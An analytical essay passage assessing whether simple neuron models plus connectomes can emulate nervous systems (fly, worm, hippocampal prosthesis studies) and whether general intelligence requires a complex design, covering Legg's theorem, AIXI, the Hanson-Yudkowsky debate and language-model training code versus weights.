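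## Whether simple cell models reproduce whole nervous systems

Tests on single neurons can't show how accurate a cell model has to be, because the same error might ruin one network and make no difference to another. A more direct test is to connect simple cell models according to a real animal's wiring and compare the network's responses with the animal's. If what each cell does for the brain is as simple as Hanson thinks, the responses should be similar.

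A network like this can fail because the cell model is wrong, for example if it leaves out something real cells do in their dendrites. It can also fail because nobody has measured the model's parameters, such as the strength of each synapse. Or the connectome may lack some of the routes by which cells affect one another. Only a wrong cell model counts directly against Hanson's claim that cells have simple models. Missing parameters and missing wiring are mainly problems for the scan, though a new kind of connection also adds to the rules the model must include.

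### A fly brain made of identical cells

The adult fruit fly's brain has more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses, and researchers have mapped nearly all of them with electron microscopes. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne et al., 2024) uses this connectome to simulate 127,400 neurons. Every neuron follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule with the same threshold, leak and delay. Each neuron excites or inhibits its targets, depending on its probable neurotransmitter. Its effect on another neuron is proportional to the number of synapses between them.

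Earlier studies of flies supplied nearly all the constants. The only free parameter was the effect of a single synapse on the next cell's voltage. The researchers set it at 0.275 millivolts, so that strong input from the sugar-sensing neurons drove one motor neuron at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. That neuron lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

In each experiment on the model, the researchers made a few sensory neurons fire and recorded which other neurons fired during the next second. With the real connectome, the sugar signal reached the motor neuron in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it did in only 1 of 100 runs. Since all the cells were identical, the difference must have come from the wiring.

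The largest test in living flies covered 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding region. The researchers bred flies in which light activates one chosen type, then checked whether the fly lifted its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would have this effect, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. That is 95 per cent correct, but because only 14 types had this effect, always guessing "no" would have scored 87 per cent. Identifying 10 of those 14 with only one false positive is more impressive.

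Some of the other predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons, which responds to low salt among other things, attracts flies. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating something very sweet, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same target cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the target strongly, and recordings agreed. Counting direct synapses would not have revealed this difference, because in the model it arises from three inhibitory neurons that cancel the second group's effect. Nobody has yet tested this explanation in a fly.

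Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91 per cent agreed with experiments, or 84 per cent without the large screen. Switching on a cell type called Phantom makes real flies lift the proboscis, but has no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so it probably works by reducing that neuron's inhibition of other cells. In the model, every neuron is silent until something drives it, so there is no inhibition to reduce. A second cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model, which leaves out neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that many neurons release as signals. When the researchers blocked a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides, real flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

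Phantom's failure seems to come from a missing parameter, each cell's resting firing rate, and Usnea's from a connection missing from the connectome. Neither failure suggests that the cells need a much longer rule. The guess about neurotransmitters was a bigger weakness. The model treats glutamate as always inhibitory, but in flies it can excite or inhibit. When the researchers treated it as excitatory, the screen's false alarm rate rose from 1 to 16 per cent, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

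These results support Hanson up to a point. Nearly all the information that makes this a model of a fly's brain comes from the scan. The ten or so constants in the cell model take about 20 bytes. Listing the two neurons that each synapse joins takes around 210 megabytes, roughly ten million times as much, though a more efficient encoding would need less.

But the predictions were mostly about whether a neuron matters to a behaviour, which is a loose test of fidelity. Shiu and colleagues say that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Making each synapse 30 per cent weaker or stronger lowered the accuracy only to 85 or 88 per cent. This suggests that brains may tolerate inaccurate cell models, but it also means that many different cell models could have passed. The two circuits are also short routes from the senses to the muscles, and the simulations last one second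 and include no learning.

### Filling in unknown parameters by training

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues let cell types differ and used machine learning to find the differences. Their model covers the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Many of these neurons don't fire spikes, so each model cell has a voltage that rises and falls smoothly. Cells of the same type share a resting voltage and a response speed, and each kind of connection between two types has its own strength per synapse. That leaves 734 numbers for machine learning to find, or between 11 and 12 per cell type.

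The researchers had no recordings to fit these numbers to, so they trained the whole network to work out how things move in clips from an animated film. A small extra network converted the model's activity into an answer. It received the activity from only one instant at a time, so the model cells had to detect the motion. The researchers then compared the cells' activity with recordings from 26 earlier studies.

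Some cells in the fly's visual system respond to light getting brighter and others to it getting darker. Experiments had established which change 32 cell types respond to, and the trained models, taken together, predicted all 32 correctly. They also identified T4 and T5, the two families of cells that flies use to detect motion, and correctly predicted that the cells feeding into them have no preference for direction. In more detailed tests of how cells respond to brief flashes, the predicted response of one of those input cells, Tm4, was wrong.

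Even without training, networks with the right connectome and random values for the unknown numbers predicted well which cells prefer brightening or darkening. They predicted direction poorly, so predicting direction required training. The connectome was essential too, because trained networks did badly when given only which cell types connect, and not which individual cells. Treating all excitatory cells as one type and all inhibitory cells as another made the predictions about as poor as random values did. A single standard cell model, like the one used for feeding, was therefore not enough for motion.

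The researchers trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same film task, but from different starting points, and training produced several different circuits. In one group of models, a cell type called T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in flies. In a second group it responded to downward motion, and in a third it had no preference. The group that matched flies performed best at the task, but only slightly, with an average error of 5.297 against 5.316 and 5.357 for the others.

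Recording one cell type would have resolved this ambiguity. The models that predicted the correct direction for T4c also predicted the correct responses in two of the cell types that feed it, while the models that predicted the opposite direction reversed both responses.

The method challenges Hanson's claim that emulation needs no understanding above the level of the cell. Lappalainen and colleagues had to know that this circuit detects motion before they could train their model of it. Nobody could write down a similar task for most parts of the human cortex. For those parts, an emulator would need to get the same numbers from recordings or a more detailed scan.

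### How many cells someone has to record

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of when recordings from a few cells are enough to predict the activity of the rest. They use an artificial network, the "teacher", to stand in for the real brain. A second network, the "student", has the same connections, but its cells start with different values for properties such as how sensitive they are to input. They train the student to reproduce the activity of some of the teacher's cells, then check whether it also matches the rest.

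The journal version, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, shows that a connectome often isn't enough to predict neural activity. A student network can have the teacher network's wiring and do the same task, yet have quite different activity. Recordings from a small subset of neurons usually remove the ambiguity.

The number of neurons that must be recorded depends on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe what all the cells are doing. Suppose a circuit has 10,000 neurons, but their activity is always a mixture of 20 patterns. Recording tens of neurons might then be enough to predict the rest, and doubling the size of the circuit wouldn't change that if the number of patterns stayed at 20. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also tried the approach on two circuits from fly connectomes.

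This is encouraging, but teacher and student follow the same equations, so the theory covers only unknown parameters. If real neurons follow a rule that the student can't represent, recording more neurons will reveal the error but not fix it. A person's brain produces far more patterns of activity in a working week than a circuit doing one task. The recordings would also have to come from the living person, or from other people if cells of the same type are similar enough.

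Matching a circuit's behaviour in one state may not be enough to model it in others, as Marder's experiments on overheated crabs showed. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which neurons that behave alike in isolation can respond unpredictably when something changes all of them by the same amount. A modeller who chose the wrong settings might not find out until the emulation had to change state, for example to wake up, concentrate or panic.

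### The worm that nobody has emulated

Sceptics usually bring up *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, whose wiring diagram dates from 1986. Two projects, OpenWorm and the more recent BAAIWorm, have connected models of its neurons to a simulated body. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) describes the simulated worms' behaviour as limited and often inaccurate. Sceptics argue that if researchers still cannot reproduce such a small nervous system forty years after it was mapped, perhaps its cells are not so simple.

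The best evidence on why comes from Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a focused beam of light and glow when active. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron at a time and watched how the others responded over the next 30 seconds. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of the possible pairs in the head, and detected a signal in 1,310 of those pairs by a strict statistical standard.

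They compared this map with the responses that a standard model of the worm's cells predicts from direct and indirect connections in the connectome. The model was better than chance at identifying pairs with large responses, but it predicted the size of the responses less accurately than assuming the same response in every pair would have. Many directly connected neurons did not respond to each other, and some pairs responded strongly when the model predicted almost no response.

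One possible cause was missing parameters. Synapse counts may be a bad guide to a connection's strength, and it is often unclear whether a connection excites or inhibits. For example, the temperature-sensing neuron AFD releases glutamate, which should inhibit its neighbour AIY, but it also releases a neuropeptide, and the overall effect is to excite AIY. So Randi and colleagues used a computer to find the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

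They then looked for connections that the wiring diagram doesn't show. Neurons can release neuropeptides away from synapses, and these drift through the tissue to any cell with the right receptor. The researchers repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein for releasing neuropeptides. In normal worms, a neuron called RID activated three types of neuron, though its synapses are so few and weak that the wiring could hardly explain this. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared. Another 53 pairs of neurons passed signals in normal worms but not in mutants, and some of these signals took less than a second. Neuropeptides therefore carry some of the fast signals that many people had attributed to synapses alone.

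This helps to explain the failure of connectome models, and it means the cell model must be longer. How much longer depends on how many kinds of neuropeptide and receptor there are. Suppose a human brain has 1,000 working combinations of the two, and each needs ten 16-bit parameters for how cells release the molecule, how it spreads and what it does on arrival. These parameters would take 20 kilobytes, far less than the tens of megabytes that the previous section allowed for all the cell models. Finding out which cells release and receive each neuropeptide would be much harder, because an ordinary connectome doesn't record it.

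Missing wiring explains only part of the mismatch. The mutants matched the wiring-based model better than normal worms did, but still badly. Some of the remaining mismatch is variation that no fixed model could predict, since the same pair of neurons often responded differently from one trial or worm to the next. Some may come from the model's assumptions about timing. The rest could be evidence that the cell model is wrong, but the experiment can't measure how much.

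Another result from Randi and colleagues gives Hanson's view more support. They used response curves taken directly from their measurements to describe how each neuron's activity affects every other neuron. A simulation built from these curves predicted the activity of undisturbed worms better than the connectome model did. The curves are fairly simple functions that include every route between two neurons, so they aren't models of single cells. But they show that a simple rule with measured values can predict activity better than a more biological one with guessed values.

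### Whether the worm is a fair test

Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, replies to the sceptics that the worm's cells are hard to record. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second and twists into loops that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings capture about half of the neurons when the worm is held still and less than a third when it moves. Randi and colleagues saw 186 of the 188 neurons in the head, but only by combining recordings from many immobilised worms. Their engineered worms also crawled slowly, at 0.02 millimetres per second on the drug that switched on the light-sensitive proteins, compared with 0.15 for normal worms.

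The reply convincingly explains why the parameters are missing. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* fits a model to recordings and reports success with the small set of neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards, so more data does seem to help. But the reply doesn't show that simple models would succeed with complete data. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

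Worms may also be an unusually bad guide to larger brains. Most of their neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, so they lack the protection against small errors that a spike threshold gives. Neuropeptides may work especially well as fast signals in worms, because a molecule can quickly drift across such a small brain. Randi and colleagues raise this possibility, but they add that mammals have neuropeptides in the cortex too.

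The 302 neurons also fall into 118 types, an average of fewer than three neurons per type. In a human brain with 3,000 types, the average type would have nearly 30 million members. The worm has only a few hundred neurons to control everything it does, so many of them do several jobs. One neuron in Randi's map, AVJ, seems to help with egg-laying and with crawling both forwards and backwards. In a large brain, separate cells can do separate jobs. The worm's cells could therefore be complicated even if most human ones are simple, so Hanson's argument depends less on modelling the worm successfully than the sceptics assume.

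### A device that predicts the hippocampus

Cochlear and retinal implants replace cells whose job engineers already understood. A device for the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need to form new memories, comes closer to Hanson's proposal. Theodore Berger of the University of Southern California and his collaborators spent decades working on it. They record neurons in a region called CA3, which sends signals to a region called CA1, and fit equations that predict when each recorded CA1 neuron will fire. They do this without trying to work out what the signals mean.

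Robert Hampson, Dong Song and colleagues reported the first human trial in 2018. It involved eight people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. The patients looked at an image and, after a short delay, picked it out from several others. The researchers fitted the equations to each patient's recordings and used them to predict the CA1 activity that went with correct answers. They then stimulated CA1 with that pattern while the patient looked at a new image. Performance improved by 37 per cent over the patients' baseline, and by 35 per cent in a test with delays of up to 75 minutes.

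The trial shows that researchers can fit a useful model to signals whose meaning they don't know, which answers part of Lee's complaint about artificial ears. But the device is far from replacing the hippocampus. It only added stimulation to each patient's own hippocampus, which was still working. The equations covered a few dozen neurons out of many millions, and electrodes of this kind activate whole groups of cells at once.

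A 2024 follow-up by the same group tested a simpler method in 14 patients, using one fixed stimulation pattern for each category of image. Stimulation significantly changed memory in about 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and category. Memory improved in nearly two-thirds of those cases and worsened in the rest.

### The state of emulation

Schons, a physician, led the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, whose co-authors include Philip Shiu, who worked on the fly model. Schons's guide to the report concludes that no brain model should yet be considered fully biologically accurate. The table gives his figures for the animals that researchers have tried to model. "Recorded" means the largest share of an animal's neurons that anyone has recorded cell by cell. These recordings were often slower or shorter than ideal.

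| Animal | Neurons | Recorded | Wiring | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | 50% | Complete, from nine animals | Whole nervous system with a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | 80% | In progress | Visual and swimming circuits, also tested in a robot |
| Fruit fly | About 130,000 | 1% | Complete, from two animals | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 2% | About one cubic millimetre | About 52,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
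| Human | 86 billion | Almost none | Small samples | Whole brain with guessed wiring |

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated a human brain with 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of real speed. They estimated the wiring from one researcher's MRI brain scan, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron 600 synapses on average, five to ten times fewer than a real one has. The simulation shows that computers can now handle this many simple cells. It provides no evidence about whether simple cells are good enough, because nobody could expect a model with guessed wiring to reproduce a particular brain.

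Popular descriptions of the fly model do not always match the original paper. Schons's essay says that the model's firing rates and rhythms were in line with those of real flies, but Shiu and colleagues warned against relying on the absolute rates. The model includes every neuron, and most stay silent because nothing drives them, whereas Schons says they were silenced to keep them from interfering with feeding. Even the strongest sugar signal activated only 455 neurons, or about 0.4 per cent, while a real fly's brain is active all the time.

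Pictures of a virtual fly walking are also weak evidence of an emulated brain. NeuroMechFly, the best-known simulated fly body, can walk, groom and steer in flight, but engineers wrote its biologically inspired controllers separately. When Schons wrote his guide in October 2025, connecting the body to a model of the fly's neurons was still a plan. Anyone who claims to have emulated a fly should be able to say which movements come from the connectome and which from an added controller.

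Mapping a brain's wiring is getting cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion, mostly for people to correct the computer's tracing errors. Schons, an advocate of the project, now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough, because there are better ways to enlarge and label tissue, and software can do much of the checking. Nobody has yet mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain.

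A cheaper connectome would still lack many of the numbers needed for the models. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, describes a simulation built from a connectome as "a twin of the wiring" that runs under assumed dynamics in a single state. No connectome yet labels the molecules at each synapse. Such labels would help with unknown strengths, signs and neuropeptides, and Schons expects the first maps that include them soon.

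He regards the shortage of data as the main obstacle. The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes emulation, disagrees in its newsletter *Carboncopies Connect* (2025). It argues that the hard part is now building working models from the data and proving them right, and that no validated model of any brain exists, even for animals with a few hundred neurons. The foundation is making artificial brains whose every parameter is known, so that researchers can try to reconstruct them from simulated scans and find exactly where they went wrong. Like Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's teachers, these artificial brains will not show whether real neurons follow the same rules.

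The foundation also helps to run a contest with a $100,000 prize for the first person to read a non-trivial memory or learned skill from a static map of synapses alone. Nobody had won it by the end of 2025. Hanson's plan relies on a scan to supply everything a brain has learned, but no one has yet shown that a map of synapses contains enough information to recover even one such memory.

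## Whether doing many tasks requires a complex system

If models of all the brain's cell types take a few tens of megabytes, Hanson wins his bet only if the design of a mind takes more than that. He expects it will, because people can do so many different things. Hanson writes that even if a relatively simple system can do each human task, it may take a complex system to do them all.

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described a mind as a large collection of small processes, which he called agents, each too simple to count as intelligent. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one agent finds a block, another grasps it, and others control which agent acts next. Minsky thought people would never find a single principle behind intelligence, because its power comes from the variety of the agents.

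Hanson thinks "intelligence" mostly means mental betterness, which leads him to a similar picture. In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, he compared intelligence to whatever makes New York a good city. No single part of New York makes it good, because its quality comes from thousands of little things. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job.

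"Intelligence" could be a name for a wide range of abilities that have one main cause, so the meaning of the word can't settle whether doing many tasks requires a complex system. In the same way, every lamp and kettle in a house works badly when the mains voltage is low, and a single repair improves them all.

The two sides also disagree about which abilities a substitute for a brain would need. Hanson says people who expect AI to arrive soon often think it will drop language, laughter, love and art, along with families, law and markets, as useless. He thinks most of these have functions, and that large advanced societies would usually need something like them. If he is right, a substitute worker would have to negotiate, reassure customers and notice when a colleague is joking, as well as solve problems.

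### When tasks share their parts

Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and the shortest program for each takes 10 kilobytes. Stored separately, the programs take 10,000 kilobytes. But if 9 kilobytes of every program are the same, a single system can store that part once and add 1 kilobyte for each task. That takes 9 + 1,000 = 1,009 kilobytes, about a tenth as much.

We therefore can't infer much about the length of the whole system from the number of tasks it does unless we know how much the tasks have in common. A system that does every task must be at least roughly as long as the program for the hardest one, and need not be much longer than all the separate programs put together. In the example, its length could be anywhere from 10 to 10,000 kilobytes. Hanson needs the true figure to be near the top of that range, and the fact that the system does many tasks isn't enough to show that it is.

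Sharing slows the growth but doesn't stop it. With a million tasks, the same system would take about a gigabyte, far more than the cell models. If intelligence is simple, a system must be able to work out the last kilobyte of each task for itself. If the shared 9 kilobytes include a good enough method of learning from examples, the design stays at 9 kilobytes however many tasks there are, because everything else is learned and *b* excludes learned content.

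Translation gives some idea of how much real tasks share. In 2019 Naveen Arivazhagan and colleagues at Google trained a single network to translate between English and 102 other languages, and compared it with separate networks for individual languages. The single network did better on languages with few examples, because it could use what it had learned from the others. It did worse on languages with many examples, though making the network larger recovered much of the loss. The tasks had a lot in common, but each also needed some of the network's capacity for itself.

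### Legg's theorem

A mathematical result seems to support Hanson. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that very powerful predictors must be complex.

Legg's predictors are programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, all its guesses are right. It can take any amount of time over each guess and read as much of the sequence as it needs. The complexity of a sequence is the length of its shortest description. Legg proved that any computable predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*.

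The proof starts with any predictor and builds a program that runs it. The program gets the predictor's first guess, prints the opposite digit, and gives that digit to the predictor before its next guess. It repeats this forever, so the predictor gets every digit of the sequence wrong. The program consists only of the predictor and a few extra lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor is 1,000 bytes long and the extra lines add 50, the sequence it can't learn has a complexity of at most 1,050 bytes. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bytes must therefore be at least about a million bytes long.

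Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't help, because the program can compute which digit the predictor is less likely to predict. Legg also extends the result to systems that choose actions to earn rewards. Such a system has to predict which actions will earn them, so a very powerful one must also be complex.

The theorem resembles premise 4 of Hanson's argument, but it is about predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity *n*. The sequence that defeats a predictor is generated by running a copy of that predictor and doing the opposite of what it predicts. Few things in the world behave like that, except perhaps a rival who knows exactly how you think. A human brain also has a finite description length, so some sequence of about the same complexity would defeat it too. Doing human jobs therefore can't require learning every sequence of that complexity. The theorem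 doesn't establish how large *n* would have to be for human work, or whether *n* is a useful measure of such work.

Simple predictors can also learn some very complex sequences. Legg's example is a long random string followed by 0s forever. However complex the random string is, a program that always guesses 0 will be right about every digit after it.

Another of Legg's results weakens Hanson's case more. A single short predictor can learn every sequence that isn't extraordinarily slow to compute. A sequence it can't learn must keep having digits that take at least 2ⁿ steps to compute, where *n* is the digit's position. For the 300th digit, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If the processes that people need to predict take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, the theorem doesn't rule out a short program that can learn them all.

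But this short predictor would take too long to run. To guess the digit after the first hundred, it runs every program up to 100 bits long for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 2 × 10³⁵ years. A program can be short and very general if its running time doesn't matter, but brains and AI systems have to answer in time to be useful.

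Legg notes that his proof still works if the measure of complexity includes computing time, since reversing a guess takes almost no time. So a fast predictor will always fail to predict some sequences that are almost as fast to generate. This version of the theorem helps Hanson most, because it applies to systems that people could build. But it still concerns every possible sequence of a given difficulty, and gives no figure for the ones that matter.

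Legg also proved that beyond a certain complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, nobody can prove in a given mathematical system that a particular predictor learns all the sequences it should. He concluded that the search for very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental. AI researchers have since largely worked this way, trying things out and keeping what works. This bears on how people will find such systems, but not on how long the systems will be.

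### Short definitions that nobody can run

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, is the extreme case of a short but impractical method. It takes every program that could have produced the data so far, weights each program of *L* bits by 2⁻ᴸ, and combines their predictions. If one matching program has 10 bits and another has 13, the first counts eight times as much. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's extension of the idea, chooses the actions that earn the most reward on average across all the programs that might describe its surroundings.

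The definitions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI each fit on a page, and in theory both can deal with an enormous range of problems. But Solomonoff induction, which AIXI relies on, is uncomputable. No general procedure can tell whether a program that has run for a long time without printing anything will ever print the next digit, so no computer can find all the matching programs. A substitute for a brain has to run, so AIXI doesn't qualify, and its short definition doesn't show that *b* is small. Computable approximations to Solomonoff induction exist, but Legg says they are less general and need much more data.

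The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out general methods. Suppose a program sees some examples of a yes-or-no question with their answers, and has to answer the remaining cases. Any method gets half of those cases wrong on average across every possible way of assigning the answers, which is no better than tossing a coin. With ten possible answers, as in recognising handwritten digits, it gets 90 per cent wrong. People often cite these theorems as evidence that engineers have to design an algorithm for each kind of problem, which would support Hanson's view.

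Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, reply that the average is the wrong one to take, because almost all the problems in it are random, with no pattern to learn. If every future were equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow. A general method can do better than chance if simpler patterns are more likely. They prove this but call their result extremely weak, and no computer can exactly run the algorithm they propose for doing much better. Their reply removes an argument for specialised design but doesn't show that a short, practical general method exists.

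In 2007 Legg and Hutter used the same preference for simplicity to define intelligence. They score a system by its performance across all computable environments and halve an environment's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across a wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them.

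An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe gets about 10³⁰ times less weight. An ordinary office, with its customers, software and colleagues, takes a great many bits to describe, so a system could get close to the best possible score and still be useless in one. Because this definition gives messy jobs almost no weight, it makes intelligence look simple from the start. Hanson judges a mind by how much useful work it can do, which gives those jobs far more weight.

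### The dispute with Yudkowsky

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects the two men's blog posts from late 2008 and their 2011 debate. "Foom" is a joking name for an AI improving itself so quickly that it soon overtakes everyone else. They mostly argued about whether a single project could pull ahead of the whole world this way. That depends on secrecy, computing power and competition as well as on how complicated minds are, so Hanson could be right about either foom or *b* and wrong about the other.

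Yudkowsky thought that one or two insights into the architecture of thinking might be enough to produce an AI far more capable than people. Hanson replied that a mind is powerful mainly because it has a lot of good content, such as facts, routines and strategies. He said that if a better mind needed a million small improvements, he would call most of them content, even if Yudkowsky called them architecture.

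This creates a problem for Hanson, because *b* doesn't include learned content. If content matters more than architecture, and a system can learn the content, the design could be short. Yudkowsky made nearly this point in the 2011 debate. He said Hanson's argument requires both that minds need content and that there is no "master trick" for learning or producing it. Yudkowsky thought there was one, and offered science as an example. Chemists and biologists use the same experimental method, and each field added its specialised skills later.

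Hanson answered that most innovation consists of small gains. Locomotives, for instance, became faster and more efficient through many small steps. AI Impacts reports his similar argument that research progress, as measured by citations, doesn't come in large lumps in any field. These are good reasons to expect slow progress by many people, but weaker evidence about the length of the final design, since people can reach a short design through many small corrections.

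He also cited the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Lenat's program Eurisko could modify its own rules, but after a promising start it ran out of improvements. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and spent decades on Cyc, a huge database of facts and rules that people entered by hand. Yudkowsky counted Cyc's disappointing results as evidence against Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, lists the prediction about Cyc as one of those that are fairly easy to judge. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since the systems that now answer questions on almost any subject got their knowledge by training on text, not from facts entered by hand. Hanson was right that such systems would need an enormous amount of knowledge, but wrong to expect much from entering it by hand.

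Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two have nearly the same brain areas, though some of ours are larger, and he thought five million years was too short for evolution to add much complicated machinery. Yet only humans do science, so a small change in design seems to have made a vast range of tasks possible. Hanson attributed the difference to language, which let humans pass on what they had learned and build on it. He added that chimpanzees could do many simple jobs if they were willing to take orders. Yudkowsky replied that Kanzi, an ape raised among people, picked up some human skills but did not become a scientist.

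On either explanation, the change from ape to human was probably fairly short. But it modified a brain that could already see, climb, remember faces and plan, and the comparison doesn't limit how long the design of that earlier brain is. Yudkowsky himself called human intelligence the last layer of icing on the cake. The argument concerns only the size of that last change, while *b* also includes the design of the earlier brain.

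They also disagreed about IQ. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which Yudkowsky saw as a sign of a common cause. Hanson suggested several other explanations, and later pointed out that tasks which use many of the same parts of the brain would show this pattern even if the parts varied independently. If the brain has 100 such parts of equal importance and each task uses a random 50, two tasks will share about 25 parts, and people's scores on them will have a correlation of about 0.5. Both men would therefore expect to see a general factor in test scores.

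### From Go to calculators and wheels

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. Earlier versions used one network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions, and they learned at first from human games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, learned only by playing against itself, and reached a superhuman level in three days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this as evidence for his side of the debate, because a simpler architecture had played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go. He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was clearly not a general AI.

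Hanson replied that computer scientists already had many simple general tools, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most useful software combines such tools in complicated ways, and he expected a broad AI to do the same. His reply was reasonable at the time. Go has exact rules, a clear winner and an easy way to practise, so success at it is weak evidence about work that has none of these.

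A commenter on Hanson's post about brains and cells suggested that general intelligence might be like arithmetic. People built machines to do arithmetic without understanding how the brain does it, and a calculator's method is probably much simpler than ours. The same reply applies here, because arithmetic is a single task, and Hanson has already granted that single tasks may have simple solutions. The comparison holds only if one skill underlies most of the others, which is the point in dispute.

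Readers also discussed whether a wheel is simpler than a leg. One pointed out that people didn't use wheels very much until about a thousand years ago, and that legs were far more useful until recently. Another noted that a wheel works well only if somebody builds roads, makes new wheels in factories and replaces broken ones. A leg grows, repairs itself and copes with rough ground. The wheel is simple because it depends heavily on things outside it, so a fair comparison would include the roads.

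### General-purpose models

In his reply about AlphaGo Zero, Hanson said the best evidence on whether broad, powerful systems need to be complex would be how complex existing ones are. The human brain was then the only good example, but language models are now another, at least in part.

As of late 2026, a single model can write and debug software, translate, draft contracts, teach chemistry and solve mathematical problems that most professionals cannot. Hanson's observation that AI systems can do only a small range of tasks is out of date for work done on a screen. It still holds for much manual work, and models remain unreliable on projects that would take a person weeks. They have not met Hanson's standard of doing nearly everything useful that a brain does, but they have come far closer than he expected.

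Language models have done many tasks with a fairly simple architecture. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of what Yudkowsky had written about AlphaGo Zero also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. He wrote that a very simple standard design with a lot of computing power had beaten many kinds of specialised algorithms, without any further training on the tasks.

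A language model is a network that guesses the next token, a word or piece of a word. During training, a program compares each guess with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its guesses. This program can be short. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote one of about 600 lines, called nanoGPT, that can train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model. Half the lines define the network and the other half train it. nanoGPT relies on a large library of other people's code, but Karpathy later wrote a version in plain C that does without the library and takes about a thousand lines.

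The results of training are much longer. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text. The table compares these lengths with the earlier estimate for cell models, assuming 16 bits per weight and four bytes per token.

| What one counts | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Code to train a small language model | 30 kilobytes |
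| Models of all brain cell types, including learning (illustrative) | 25 to 38 megabytes |
| A million lines of code, as a guess for a leading model | 40 megabytes |
| Weights of GPT-3 | 350 gigabytes |
| Weights of Llama 3.1 | 810 gigabytes |
| Training text of Llama 3.1 | 60 terabytes |

If we count the weights, GPT-3 is about ten thousand times longer than the cell models, which strongly supports Hanson's view. Storing each weight in 4 bits usually does little harm to a model, but it makes the model only four times shorter. Premise 4 therefore seems true of the finished system. A model that can do thousands of tasks contains a huge amount of detail, and nobody has found a short program that can do all of them without first learning from data.

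But most of that detail comes from the text. Anyone with the training code, the text and the random numbers used in training could in principle reproduce the weights, so the weights can't contain much more information than those three together. The code is by far the shortest of the three. Since *b* leaves out learned content, the training code is the best available guide to *b*, and that code may be shorter than the cell models. This is the strongest evidence against Hanson's conclusion.

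### How much of the design is in the data

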